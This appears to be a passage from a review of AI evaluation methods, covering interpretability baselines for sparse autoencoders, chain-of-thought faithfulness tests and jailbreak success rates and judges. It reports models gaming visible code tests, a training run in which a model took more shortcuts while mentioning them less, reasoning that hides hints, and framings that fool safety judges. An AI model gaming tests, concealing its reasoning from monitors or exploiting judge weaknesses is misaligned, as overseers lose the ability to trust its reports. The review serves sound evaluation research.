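The weights stay the same when the directions change, so a feature can still fire on the same words. Real networks do more than multiply by a matrix, and Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks only preserve this structure or add to it. Either way, the score measures how easily someone can predict when a feature fires. This is useful, but it doesn't measure whether the network learned a concept.

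Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained from random networks with a simple additional measure, the entropy of the tokens on which a feature fires, which is higher if the feature fires on many different tokens. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, and some features fired on many different words and still had accurate descriptions. Features in random networks mostly fired on one or a few tokens. The noise control had high entropy but poor descriptions, so entropy alone would be a bad measure of quality. The paper claims only that average interpretability scores can't show whether sparse autoencoders find more in trained networks, not that they find nothing more.

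### Other metrics on the same test

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on one layer of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, with several metrics from their benchmark.

| Metric | What it tests | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Can a few features identify a labelled concept, such as a profession? | Trained, clearly |
| Spurious correlation removal | Does deleting gender features stop a classifier from using gender to guess professions? | Trained, clearly |
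| Automatic interpretability | Does the description predict when the feature fires? | Trained, slightly |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Does deleting one concept's features harm only that concept's classifier? | Random |

The two clear results come from metrics that use human labels, which are harder to score well on with features for single words. But some of the gap comes from the networks themselves, because the trained network's activations contained more information for any autoencoder to find. A classifier that used all of the activations was right 94% of the time with the trained network and 84% of the time with the random one.

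Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading the last row as a failure of the metric. The metric measures changes in a classifier's accuracy, and the random network's classifiers started from a much lower accuracy. The researchers designed the metric to compare autoencoders for the same network, and this result is only weak evidence against that use. It does rule out using the score to compare different networks.

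They suggest that interpretability scores may have differed slightly here partly because Heap and colleagues mainly used a different scoring method. But when Heap and colleagues tried whole-passage predictions like those in SAEBench, trained and random networks again got similar scores. A slight difference on one layer of one model is also hard to interpret. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varies the text collection, the sampled examples, the model that writes the descriptions, and the descriptions' wording, and attributes most of the variance in these scores to such choices.

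### Random baselines in 2026

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the weight test on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. Autoencoders for the random network could still get high interpretability scores. But according to the paper's description, the feature fires in 12 of the 14 test passages, so a judge that always answered "yes" would score about 0.86.

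Their own metric did much better. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same activations from different random starting values, and counted a feature as stable if a close match appeared in at least 95% of the others. About half of the features were stable for the trained network, but far fewer were for the random one. Stability therefore depends on training, but it is a form of reliability, which even an edge detector has, because it gives the same picture every time.

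*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features directly in a model's raw activations, without an autoencoder, and this method passes the test more clearly. The scores were 0.801 for the trained Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.608 for one with random weights. For Mistral 7B, they were 0.844 and 0.679. With a threshold of 0.75, the method found none of 175 concepts in the random Qwen model and 11 in the random Mistral. The paper used only one set of random weights per model, but the result shows that interpretability metrics can pass this test.

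*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder. It gave random, fixed values to either the dictionary's directions or the patterns that make features fire, and trained the rest. In a milder version, the directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. The paper reports that these baselines match fully trained autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts in a model.

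"Match" is fair for the mild version but too generous for the others. With fixed directions, the editing score was only 0.57 to 0.62, and with fixed firing patterns, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7. The mild version also isn't very random, because an autoencoder can learn a lot within its limit. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could still reach a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to that starting point.

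The sparse probing result is harder to dismiss. In one setting, an autoencoder with completely random directions scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. Sparse probing separated trained from random networks in SAEBench, but barely separated trained from partly random autoencoders in their study. Researchers need the SAEBench comparison to find out whether a network learned a concept, and the comparison with partly random autoencoders to find out whether a new autoencoder is any good.

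### Wrong explanations that pass

If someone shifts a plain gradient map ten pixels to the left, the new map depends on the network's weights and training labels just as much as the original. It therefore passes both of the 2018 tests, even though it highlights the wrong pixels. Passing shows that an explanation depends on what the network learned. To check whether the explanation is right, researchers need cases where they know the answer, like the photos of the espresso and the baboon.

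Korznikov and colleagues trained four types of sparse autoencoder on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four reconstructed the activations fairly well, explaining 71% of the variance. One type, TopK, recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

These artificial features fired independently of each other, which real features probably don't, and Chaszczewicz cautions that results on data with known answers may not carry over to real data. The results also depend on how the artificial data is constructed. When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another type, BatchTopK, recovered only three.

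## Do faithfulness scores for written reasoning measure faithfulness?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text that researchers call a chain of thought. Developers read these texts for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a task. This works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer.

Reasoning can be correct but unfaithful. A model that memorized the answer to an exam question during training may write a valid derivation that played no part in producing its answer. Reasoning that contains a mistake can also be faithful, if that mistake led to the wrong answer.

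Researchers test for faithfulness in two main ways. They remove or alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, or they plant a hint in the question and, if the model follows it, see whether the reasoning mentions it. Scores from both tests have turned out to depend heavily on things other than faithfulness.

### Taking the reasoning away

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions and interfered with its reasoning in four ways:

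- Early answering: they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer.
- Adding mistakes: they put an error into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- Filler: they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, in case the model only needed the extra computation.
- Paraphrasing: they reworded the reasoning, in case the exact wording carried a hidden code.

The written reasoning clearly influenced the model's answer to one algebra problem, in which 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly concluded that 7.2% of the population have at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

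The dots didn't improve accuracy and the paraphrases barely reduced it, so the model probably wasn't relying on extra computation or a hidden code. Results on the other two tests varied widely across question sets. Reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a cheaper score:

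unfaithfulness = questions with the same answer with and without reasoning / all questions

The score is based on the idea that if reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model probably wrote it to fit a conclusion it had already reached. Among models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, the 13-billion-parameter model had the lowest unfaithfulness score on six of the eight sets. On most sets, the score rose steadily as models grew beyond that size. The paper concludes that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model than the best available.

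### When the model already knows the answer

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the comparison with three families of open models. In the Pythia family, measured unfaithfulness fell and then rose with size, as in the original study, but was lowest at one billion parameters. In the Llama 2 family, it tended to rise from the smallest model (7 billion) to the largest (70 billion). The pattern therefore wasn't limited to the models in the original study, but it may not reflect differences in faithfulness.

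The largest Llama 2 model gave the same answer with and without reasoning to 91.9% of the questions in an easy science set. It was right 92.4% of the time without reasoning and 91.8% of the time with it. Two right answers to a multiple-choice question are the same answer, so its unfaithfulness could not have been lower than

0.924 + 0.918 − 1 = 0.842

The model would have scored at least 84% unfaithful even if all its reasoning had been faithful. A model that always answered correctly would score 100% unfaithful, regardless of the reasoning it wrote.

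The smallest Pythia model scored 99.6% on a harder science set for a different reason. It was right only 24% of the time, about as often as guessing would be, and chose one letter much more often than the others. On another set, where the correct option always came first, it was right 100% of the time without reasoning.

To correct for this habit, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options, asked for an answer without reasoning again, and calculated N, the share of questions on which the model chose the same letter as before. They then divided by it:

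corrected unfaithfulness = unfaithfulness / N

Here is how the correction affects three invented models, with four options per question.

| Model | Unfaithfulness | N | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Guesses at random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Always right | 1.00 | 0.25 | 4 |

The correction gives the model that always picks A the same score as the random guesser, but the model that is always right still gets the worst score. Across the real models and question sets, accuracy accounted for 2.5% of the variance in the original score in a linear fit (R² = 0.025) and 74% in the corrected score. The original score's relation with accuracy was so weak partly because some of the weakest models scored as high as the strongest.

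Dividing by N produces some of this correlation, as the invented models show. But Bentham and colleagues also tried a version without the division, in which they shuffled the options between the two answers and compared the content of the chosen options. This version was even more strongly related to accuracy (R² = 0.86).

The problem was already visible in the 2023 results. Across the eight question sets, the Spearman correlation between the early-answering score, where higher means more faithful, and accuracy without reasoning is −0.92, calculated from the figures in that paper. Lanham and colleagues noticed the connection and suggested that the model relied more on reasoning when it couldn't do the task without it. That plausibly explains when a model needs to reason, but it doesn't show that the model's reasoning about easy questions misrepresents how it got the answer.

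Lanham and colleagues presented each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, and stated that reasoning can be faithful even if the model writes it after settling on an answer. Whether a model needs its reasoning still matters. If it can reach the same answer without writing anything, errors or omissions in the text won't make its answer worse, so a monitor should trust the text less. The score is a useful measure of how much a model relies on the text, but a poor basis for deciding that a strong model's reasoning is less faithful than a weak one's.

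Researchers still use the four tests, sometimes with better controls. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports that reasoning is more faithful in languages with fewer resources, such as training text. Models also tend to be less accurate in those languages, which could explain the result instead. The paper therefore repeats its analysis using only correct answers, and again adjusting for the model's confidence.

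### Erasing a step from the model

A model can still use a fact to answer after that fact is deleted from its written reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to erase the fact from the model itself. They had four small models reason about multiple-choice questions, then split the reasoning into sentences. For each sentence, they trained a copy of the model to give that sentence's content a lower probability, then asked the copy to answer without reasoning. They counted the reasoning as faithful if erasing any single sentence changed the answer.

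The team used only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. All of these would have counted as unfaithful under the 2023 score. But erasing a sentence changed the answer in 22% to 71% of cases, depending on the model and the question set. The models often depended on what the reasoning said, even though they didn't need to write it down.

Erasing knowledge can also damage a model in general, so the team gave the altered copies a broad knowledge test. Average scores fell by at most 0.3 points. On 20 other questions from the same set, the copies kept 95% to 99.5% of the original answers on average. Some answers will still change by chance. If each erasure changes 3% of unrelated answers and the reasoning has five sentences, about 14% of cases will show at least one such change (1 − 0.97⁵). Most of the results are well above 14%.

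The method gave higher faithfulness scores than adding mistakes to the text in 12 of 16 comparisons. Tutek and colleagues regard even these scores as a lower bound, because a model may know several routes to an answer, and erasing one may not change the answer. They advise against reading an unchanged answer as proof of unfaithfulness.

Human ratings did little to confirm the scores. People rated how well a sentence supported the answer in 100 examples, and their ratings barely correlated (0.15) with the effect of erasing that sentence. Tutek and colleagues take this as further evidence that convincing reasoning and faithful reasoning are different things. But imprecise erasing would also lower the correlation, and they acknowledge that current erasing methods are imprecise.

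### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Hint tests use cases where at least one influence on the answer is known. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably affected it. The score is the share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint, so someone has to decide what counts as an acknowledgement.

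Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, shows how much the faithfulness score depends on that decision. He collected 10,276 cases in which 12 open models had switched to the hinted answer, and classified them in three ways. A list of 38 search patterns for phrases such as "the professor suggested" gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%. When a panel of three language models also voted on the cases the patterns had missed, the rate rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which Young used as a separate judge, gave 69.7%.

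In a typical disagreement, the model wrote that the professor suggested B, then worked through the chemistry and wrote that this also led to B. The patterns matched the mention of the professor, so they counted the case as faithful. The judge, which was supposed to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, treated the analysis as independent work and counted the case as unfaithful.

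Young considers both readings defensible, but the stricter one seems closer to the definition of faithfulness. The model had given another answer before it saw the hint, so a claim to have reached B independently is probably false. A monitor who only wants to know that the model had seen a professor's opinion might still prefer the looser reading, because a passing mention is enough to reveal that, and the monitor can then check the answer.

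The gap between the panel and the judge depended on the kind of hint:

| Hint | Patterns and panel | Sonnet judge | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model's own earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata attached to the question | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Information obtained unethically | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Code for grading the answer | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

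Kappa measures how far two classifiers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. For opinions, the two methods agreed on 1,149 of 2,034 cases, or 56.5%. The panel method accepted 97.2% of the cases and the judge accepted 53.9%. Two classifiers that accepted cases at random at those rates would agree 0.972 × 0.539 + 0.028 × 0.461 = 53.7% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or 0.06.

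The raw counts suggest that the two methods differ mostly in how strict they are, despite the low kappa. The judge rejected 54 of the 56 cases that the panel method rejected, plus 883 others. With acceptance rates this far apart, kappa couldn't have exceeded about 0.06 even if the judge had rejected all 56. For metadata hints, the methods disagreed in both directions because the judge accepted vague phrases such as "expected format" as references to the hint, and the patterns did not.

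The choice of method also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models with the panel method (98.9%) and seventh with the judge (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, but this estimate is imprecise because there were so few models (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.90).

Comparing scores between papers is riskier still. Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, acknowledged hints 39% of the time. Young reported 94.8% with the panel method and 74.8% with the judge. Part of the difference comes from Young's use of different prompts and a different version of the model, rather than from the classifiers. Young also had no human labels, so we don't know which of his three methods people would agree with most.

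### Reasoning that leaves something out

A more basic objection is that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, since any explanation of reasonable length leaves out some influences. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, took cases that a hint test had classed as unfaithful and replaced the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, they counted the reasoning as faithful because it had affected the answer. Suppose a professor's hint leads a model to consider option B first, and the model then finds an argument for B and chooses B because of it. The argument helped produce the answer, even if the text never explains why the model considered B first.

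This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats an unmentioned hint as proof that the rest of the reasoning is made up. But the dots test also has weaknesses. Replacing a model's reasoning with three dots gives it an unusual input, which might itself change some answers. More importantly, the text can affect the answer and still omit the influence a monitor is looking for. If the hint were a way to cheat on a test, an explanation that omitted it would fail at its main purpose, even if it were otherwise informative.

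*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) separates these issues by dividing faithfulness into three properties. Reasoning is sufficient if it is enough to determine the answer. It is complete if the question adds nothing relevant to the answer beyond what the reasoning contains. It is necessary if changing it would change the answer. Reasoning that leads a model to B but doesn't mention the professor is necessary but incomplete, so the dots test would count it as faithful and a hint test would count it as unfaithful.

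Jia and colleagues built several metrics for these properties and, unusually, checked them against an outside criterion. They took questions on which two models had changed their answers after being given a hint, and had four LLM judges decide whether the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. The reasoning did so in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, so a good metric should give Qwen3-8B a higher faithfulness score.

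The metrics based on how well the reasoning predicts the answer, and on how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the reasoning or the question, gave the right order. One metric that gave the wrong order compares the probabilities a model assigns to each answer with and without seeing its reasoning, much as the 2023 score compares the answers themselves. A larger difference should mean that the reasoning matters more, but the difference was smaller for Qwen3-8B, and this result was statistically significant.

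A second metric hides the question from the model instead. In a model trained to repair code, the metric's value depended strongly on how certain the model was of its answer, so certainty was a confounder.

These checks compare only two models, so a metric that carried no information would still have an even chance of ranking them correctly. The outside criterion also depends on judging whether the reasoning mentions a hint, and Young's classifiers disagreed on that kind of judgement. The order of the two models is probably right, because the gap between them is 35 points, larger than the gap between Young's two main methods for any single model. But matching this criterion mainly shows that a metric predicts acknowledgement of hints.

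### Fewer mentions, more shortcuts

Training can change what a model discloses in its reasoning without improving its behavior. Jia and colleagues trained a small model to repair faulty code and rewarded it for passing a set of visible tests. It learned to write solutions that listed the expected outputs, so nearly all passed the visible tests but only about a third passed hidden ones. With ordinary training, the model almost never disclosed this trick in its reasoning. Some altered training methods made it do so much more often, but it kept using the trick.

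*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

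If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the rise in signs, the number it took silently would rise from 11 to 46, and the number it discussed openly would fall from 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words in the reasoning would have reported a 61% improvement, even though the model was cheating more often and hiding it four times as often.

The run was small and not part of any released model. In a comparable run where the process that set the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

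One metric did correctly show that the reasoning had become less informative. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. Google could calculate that share because it could look for shortcuts in the solutions without relying on what the model wrote about them. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why the company doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

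## Do jailbreak success rates measure harm?

The results of hint tests depend on who decides whether a model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. Jailbreak tests have a similar problem. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model produce content that it normally refuses to produce, such as instructions for a crime. Testers usually report how well a jailbreak works, or how well a model resists it, as an attack success rate. Producing one takes five steps:

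1. The testers choose a set of forbidden requests.
2. They alter each request with the jailbreak method.
3. They collect one or more replies to each request from the model.
4. A judge decides whether each reply is a success. The judge can be a person, a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier or a prompted language model. If it gives scores, the testers set a threshold.
5. The testers combine the verdicts for each request and report the share of requests on which the attack succeeded.

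Many studies count a request as a success if one attempt out of 50 works, so the published success rate often isn't the share of attempts that succeeded.

### Replies that neither refuse nor help

Many early studies counted every reply that wasn't an explicit refusal as a success. Yong and colleagues, for example, reported a 43% success rate against OpenAI's GPT-4 by only translating requests into a little-spoken language. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this result in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* and got mostly vacuous or incoherent replies. The original study had printed the beginning of a reply that looked like bomb-making instructions, but the full replies contained no usable information about explosives.

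The team then built StrongREJECT, a benchmark with 313 forbidden requests and an LLM judge. The judge decides whether a reply is a refusal (1 or 0) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, on scales from 1 to 5 that are then converted to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A reply that doesn't refuse but gets a 2 for specificity and a 3 for being convincing scores (0.25 + 0.5)/2, or about 0.38. A metric that only counts non-refusals would give it a 1. The formula can still give a high score to a reply that is specific and convincing but wrong.

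To compare judges, Souly and colleagues had five people rate each of 1,361 replies. The table shows how far some judges' ratings were from the human ratings on average, and how closely their rankings of jailbreak methods against GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking.

| Judge | Average error (scale 0 to 1) | Spearman correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | −0.394 |
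| GPT-4, asked how harmful the reply is | +0.208 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.012 | 0.846 |

The search for refusal phrases overstated success and tended to rank the less useful methods higher. The moderation service understated success, perhaps because, like the toxicity classifiers discussed earlier, it can miss harmful instructions in polite language. The figures for StrongREJECT come from its developers, but another team's HarmBench classifier did almost as well.

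Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks that prevent refusals produce worse replies because they also make models less able to answer. To test this, they applied 37 jailbreak methods to forbidden requests given to Dolphin, a model without safety training that would have answered anyway, and to harmless exam questions given to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the methods that got the fewest refusals from safety-trained models tended to get the worst answers.

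However, the study counted refusals with the same kind of phrase search, which treats a garbled reply as a willing one. Some methods may have had few refusals because they confused the models. The loss of ability is still real, but it's less clear that making a model willing causes it. Two methods that used a second language model to reword requests were exceptions, and often got useful answers from these 2024 models. An attacker who could pick the best of the 37 methods for each request would have scored between 0.95 and 0.99, so the poor results of most single methods didn't mean that the models were safe.

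Jailbreak success rates still depend heavily on whether they count all non-refusals or only compliance. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge 900 replies from a small open model. Gemini classed 52.0% as non-refusals but only 16.9% as compliance.

A score that includes usefulness will also be higher for a more capable model, even if its safety training is equally strong. That is appropriate for someone who wants to know how much help an attacker would get, but not for someone comparing safety training. (AgentHarm and R-Judge, two safety benchmarks for AI agents, raise a similar question about ability, which the next section covers.)

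### One attempt against 392

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. First, the rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, which the paper calls conceptual coherence. A medical trial would fail this condition if it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Second, each rate must validly measure the quantity it is meant to estimate, which the paper calls measurement validity.

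Their main example is a study by Huang and colleagues, which reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an established rival. The new method varied the settings that control randomness in a model's replies. It collected eight replies with each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. The rival got a single reply per request. If each reply has only a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is

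1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98

When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, the success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. But the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the replies became more random. An invented example with ten requests shows how this can happen. At one setting, two requests always succeed and eight never do, while at another, each request succeeds 20% of the time. The single-attempt success rate is 20% at both settings. After 50 attempts, the share of requests that have succeeded at least once is still 20% at the first setting but practically 100% at the second.

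They also sent 160 requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, 50 times each. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In the study that the requests came from, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% with about as many attempts, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but a jailbreak's best-of-many success rate should at least be higher than the rate from repeating the plain request.

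A best-of-many rate can be valid because real attackers can try again. The 89% is a reasonable estimate of how often someone with 392 attempts would succeed, but it can't show that the method is better than one that got a single attempt.

Another fault with those 160 requests is that some did not violate AI companies' usage policies, although all of them were supposed to. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The original study also reported success rates above 80% for political requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests and found that answering would clearly violate the policy in one case, might in seven, and clearly would not in two. The attack success rate is a less valid measure because it counted sensible answers to permitted questions as successful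 attacks.

### Judges that respond to style

Like a faithfulness score, a judge can agree with people because of a confounder. If most safe replies in the test set begin with an apology, the judge can match human labels just by detecting apologies.

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 language models on choosing the safer of two replies. In one test, the replies were identical except that one began with an apology. The right answer was a tie, but the apology shifted preferences by up to 98%. GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the reply with the apology, while Cohere's Command R tended to choose the one without it.

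That test exaggerates the effect on real evaluations, because the judge had no other basis for choosing between the replies. When the replies came from two different models, adding apologies to one model's replies changed its win rate by at most 15 percentage points. Swapping the order of the replies had a larger effect, of up to 29 points. Judges that agreed more with people weren't necessarily less sensitive to such features, so Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant recommend testing both agreement and sensitivity.

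Style also affects judges that grade one reply at a time. In *KNOW THY JUDGE*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 replies, half of them harmful, in the style of a story. A human annotator gave the rewritten replies the same labels as the originals. The HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the 50 harmful replies before the rewrite and 36% after it. Two other classifiers also missed more, but Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer.

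Rewriting a reply might remove some of its harmful detail. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by adding fixed text before or after the replies and leaving the replies themselves unchanged. They used 300 harmful replies, 300 refusals, nine added texts and eight judges. To separate the effect of the added text from the judges' ordinary inconsistency, they also had most of the judges grade the same replies three times without added text.

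Most judges rarely changed their verdicts, but particular alterations misled a few of them much more often. Adding a short refusal and then a "hypothetical" framing changed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", compared with 0.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o-mini gave inconsistent verdicts on only 0.5% of unaltered replies. Llama Guard 4 changed 12.3% of its correct verdicts when the harmful text came with a claim that it was for a university course. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, another model built to screen content, changed at most 1.2% of its verdicts under any alteration, which was less than its rate of inconsistency on unaltered replies.

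GPT-4o-mini changed 1.7% of its verdicts, down from 19.9%, when given a shorter grading prompt with an instruction to ignore tone and framing. The original prompt already included a warning about replies that refuse and then comply, so a warning alone doesn't guarantee stable verdicts. Zhou and colleagues didn't test the largest models as judges, and the replies they used came from models that are now several years old.

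Small judge models can also fail on ordinary jailbreak replies. Bin Safi had eight language models sort the same 900 replies into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The models classed between 1.0% and 24.8% of the replies as compliance. People classed 27.1% of a small sample as compliance, so the higher figures were probably closer to the truth. Of 900 replies from a second model, Llama 3.1 8B classed none as compliance, yet its labels matched the reference judge's on 78.0% of them. A judge that labelled every reply a refusal would have matched on 71.6%.

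The instructions described retreating into fiction or educational overviews as signs of evasion, and the small judges seem to have applied this to harmful answers presented as stories. Counting how often a judge uses each label makes the failure obvious. Even without the three small judges, the rest still disagreed, with the highest compliance rate 2.0 times the lowest on the first set and 2.7 times on the second.

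### Correcting for a judge's errors

If we know how often a judge makes each kind of error, we can calculate how they affect the success rate. Let p be the true share of harmful replies. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The judge's positive verdicts consist of the harmful replies it catches and the harmless ones it flags:

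observed rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

If a judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, and 10% of replies are harmful, the observed success rate is 0.09 + 0.18 = 27%, and two thirds of the apparent successes are false alarms. If 30% are harmful, the observed rate is 0.27 + 0.14 = 41%. A developer who cut harmful replies from 30% to 10%, a two-thirds reduction, would therefore see the observed rate fall by only a third. A model that never produced anything harmful would still have an observed success rate of 20%. When more than two thirds of replies are harmful, the observed rate is too low, because missed harmful replies outnumber false alarms.

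Solving the equation for p gives the correction:

p = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the observed 27%, the corrected rate is (0.27 − 0.20)/0.70, or 10%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges, with the error rates estimated from replies that people have also labelled.

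*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) shows how large the bias is in practice. It compares four judges on 596 replies that people had also labelled. People considered 45% of the replies harmful. The figures below are calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy that Gao reports.

| Judge | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies flagged | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
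| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 3% |

The last three are small language models with a grading prompt that Gao didn't tune, so their results show how poorly a carelessly chosen judge can perform, not how well LLM judges perform in general.

For judges that flag too many replies, Gao suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the observed rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged replies that are harmful). For the HarmBench classifier, 53% × 0.835 gives 44%, close to the true 45%. But this ignores missed harm, so it would move Qwen2.5-7B's 8% slightly further from the true rate. Precision also depends on how common harmful replies are. If only 5% of replies were harmful, the HarmBench classifier would flag about 20%, and multiplying by 0.835 would give 17%. The Rogan-Gladen formula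 would recover the 5%, provided the classifier's two error rates stayed the same.

### When the correction fails

The formula divides by the difference between the two rates, so it can't work for a judge that flags harmful and harmless replies equally often. Even with a decent judge, the correction requires many human labels. Suppose people have labelled 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies to estimate the rates of 0.9 and 0.2. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives a 95% confidence interval of about 10 percentage points on either side of a corrected rate of 10%, however many replies the judge grades. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, so labelling more harmless replies would help. Lee and colleagues propose a procedure that allocates labels accordingly.

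More labels don't help if they come from a model on which the judge makes different errors. Lee and colleagues prove that the correction stays valid on new data if the judge's errors depend only on whether a reply is truly a success. The experiments with stories and apologies give good reason to doubt that this condition holds, since models and jailbreaks differ in style. Chouldechova and colleagues cite another team's finding that two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's style of refusal for compliance but rarely made this mistake with other models.

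They also show that a judge can be equally accurate on two equally harmful systems and still make one look safer, because it makes different mistakes on each. In their hypothetical case, both systems produce harmful replies half of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's replies. For one system, it catches 90% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, so the observed rate is 60%. For the other, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the observed rate is 46%.

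Correcting a judge's verdicts with one set of error rates for both systems can make such a comparison worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example, using biology exam questions rather than jailbreaks. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and the correction with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind. The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its true and false positive rates differed by only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better. A method that relies more heavily on human labels got the direction right but overstated the gap at 14.9 points.

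Repeated attempts can also inflate the measured success rate, because the judge can make a mistake on each reply. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and an attacker collects 100 of them, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Correcting the success rate over repeated attempts with the judge's false positive rate for single replies would remove only a small part of the error.

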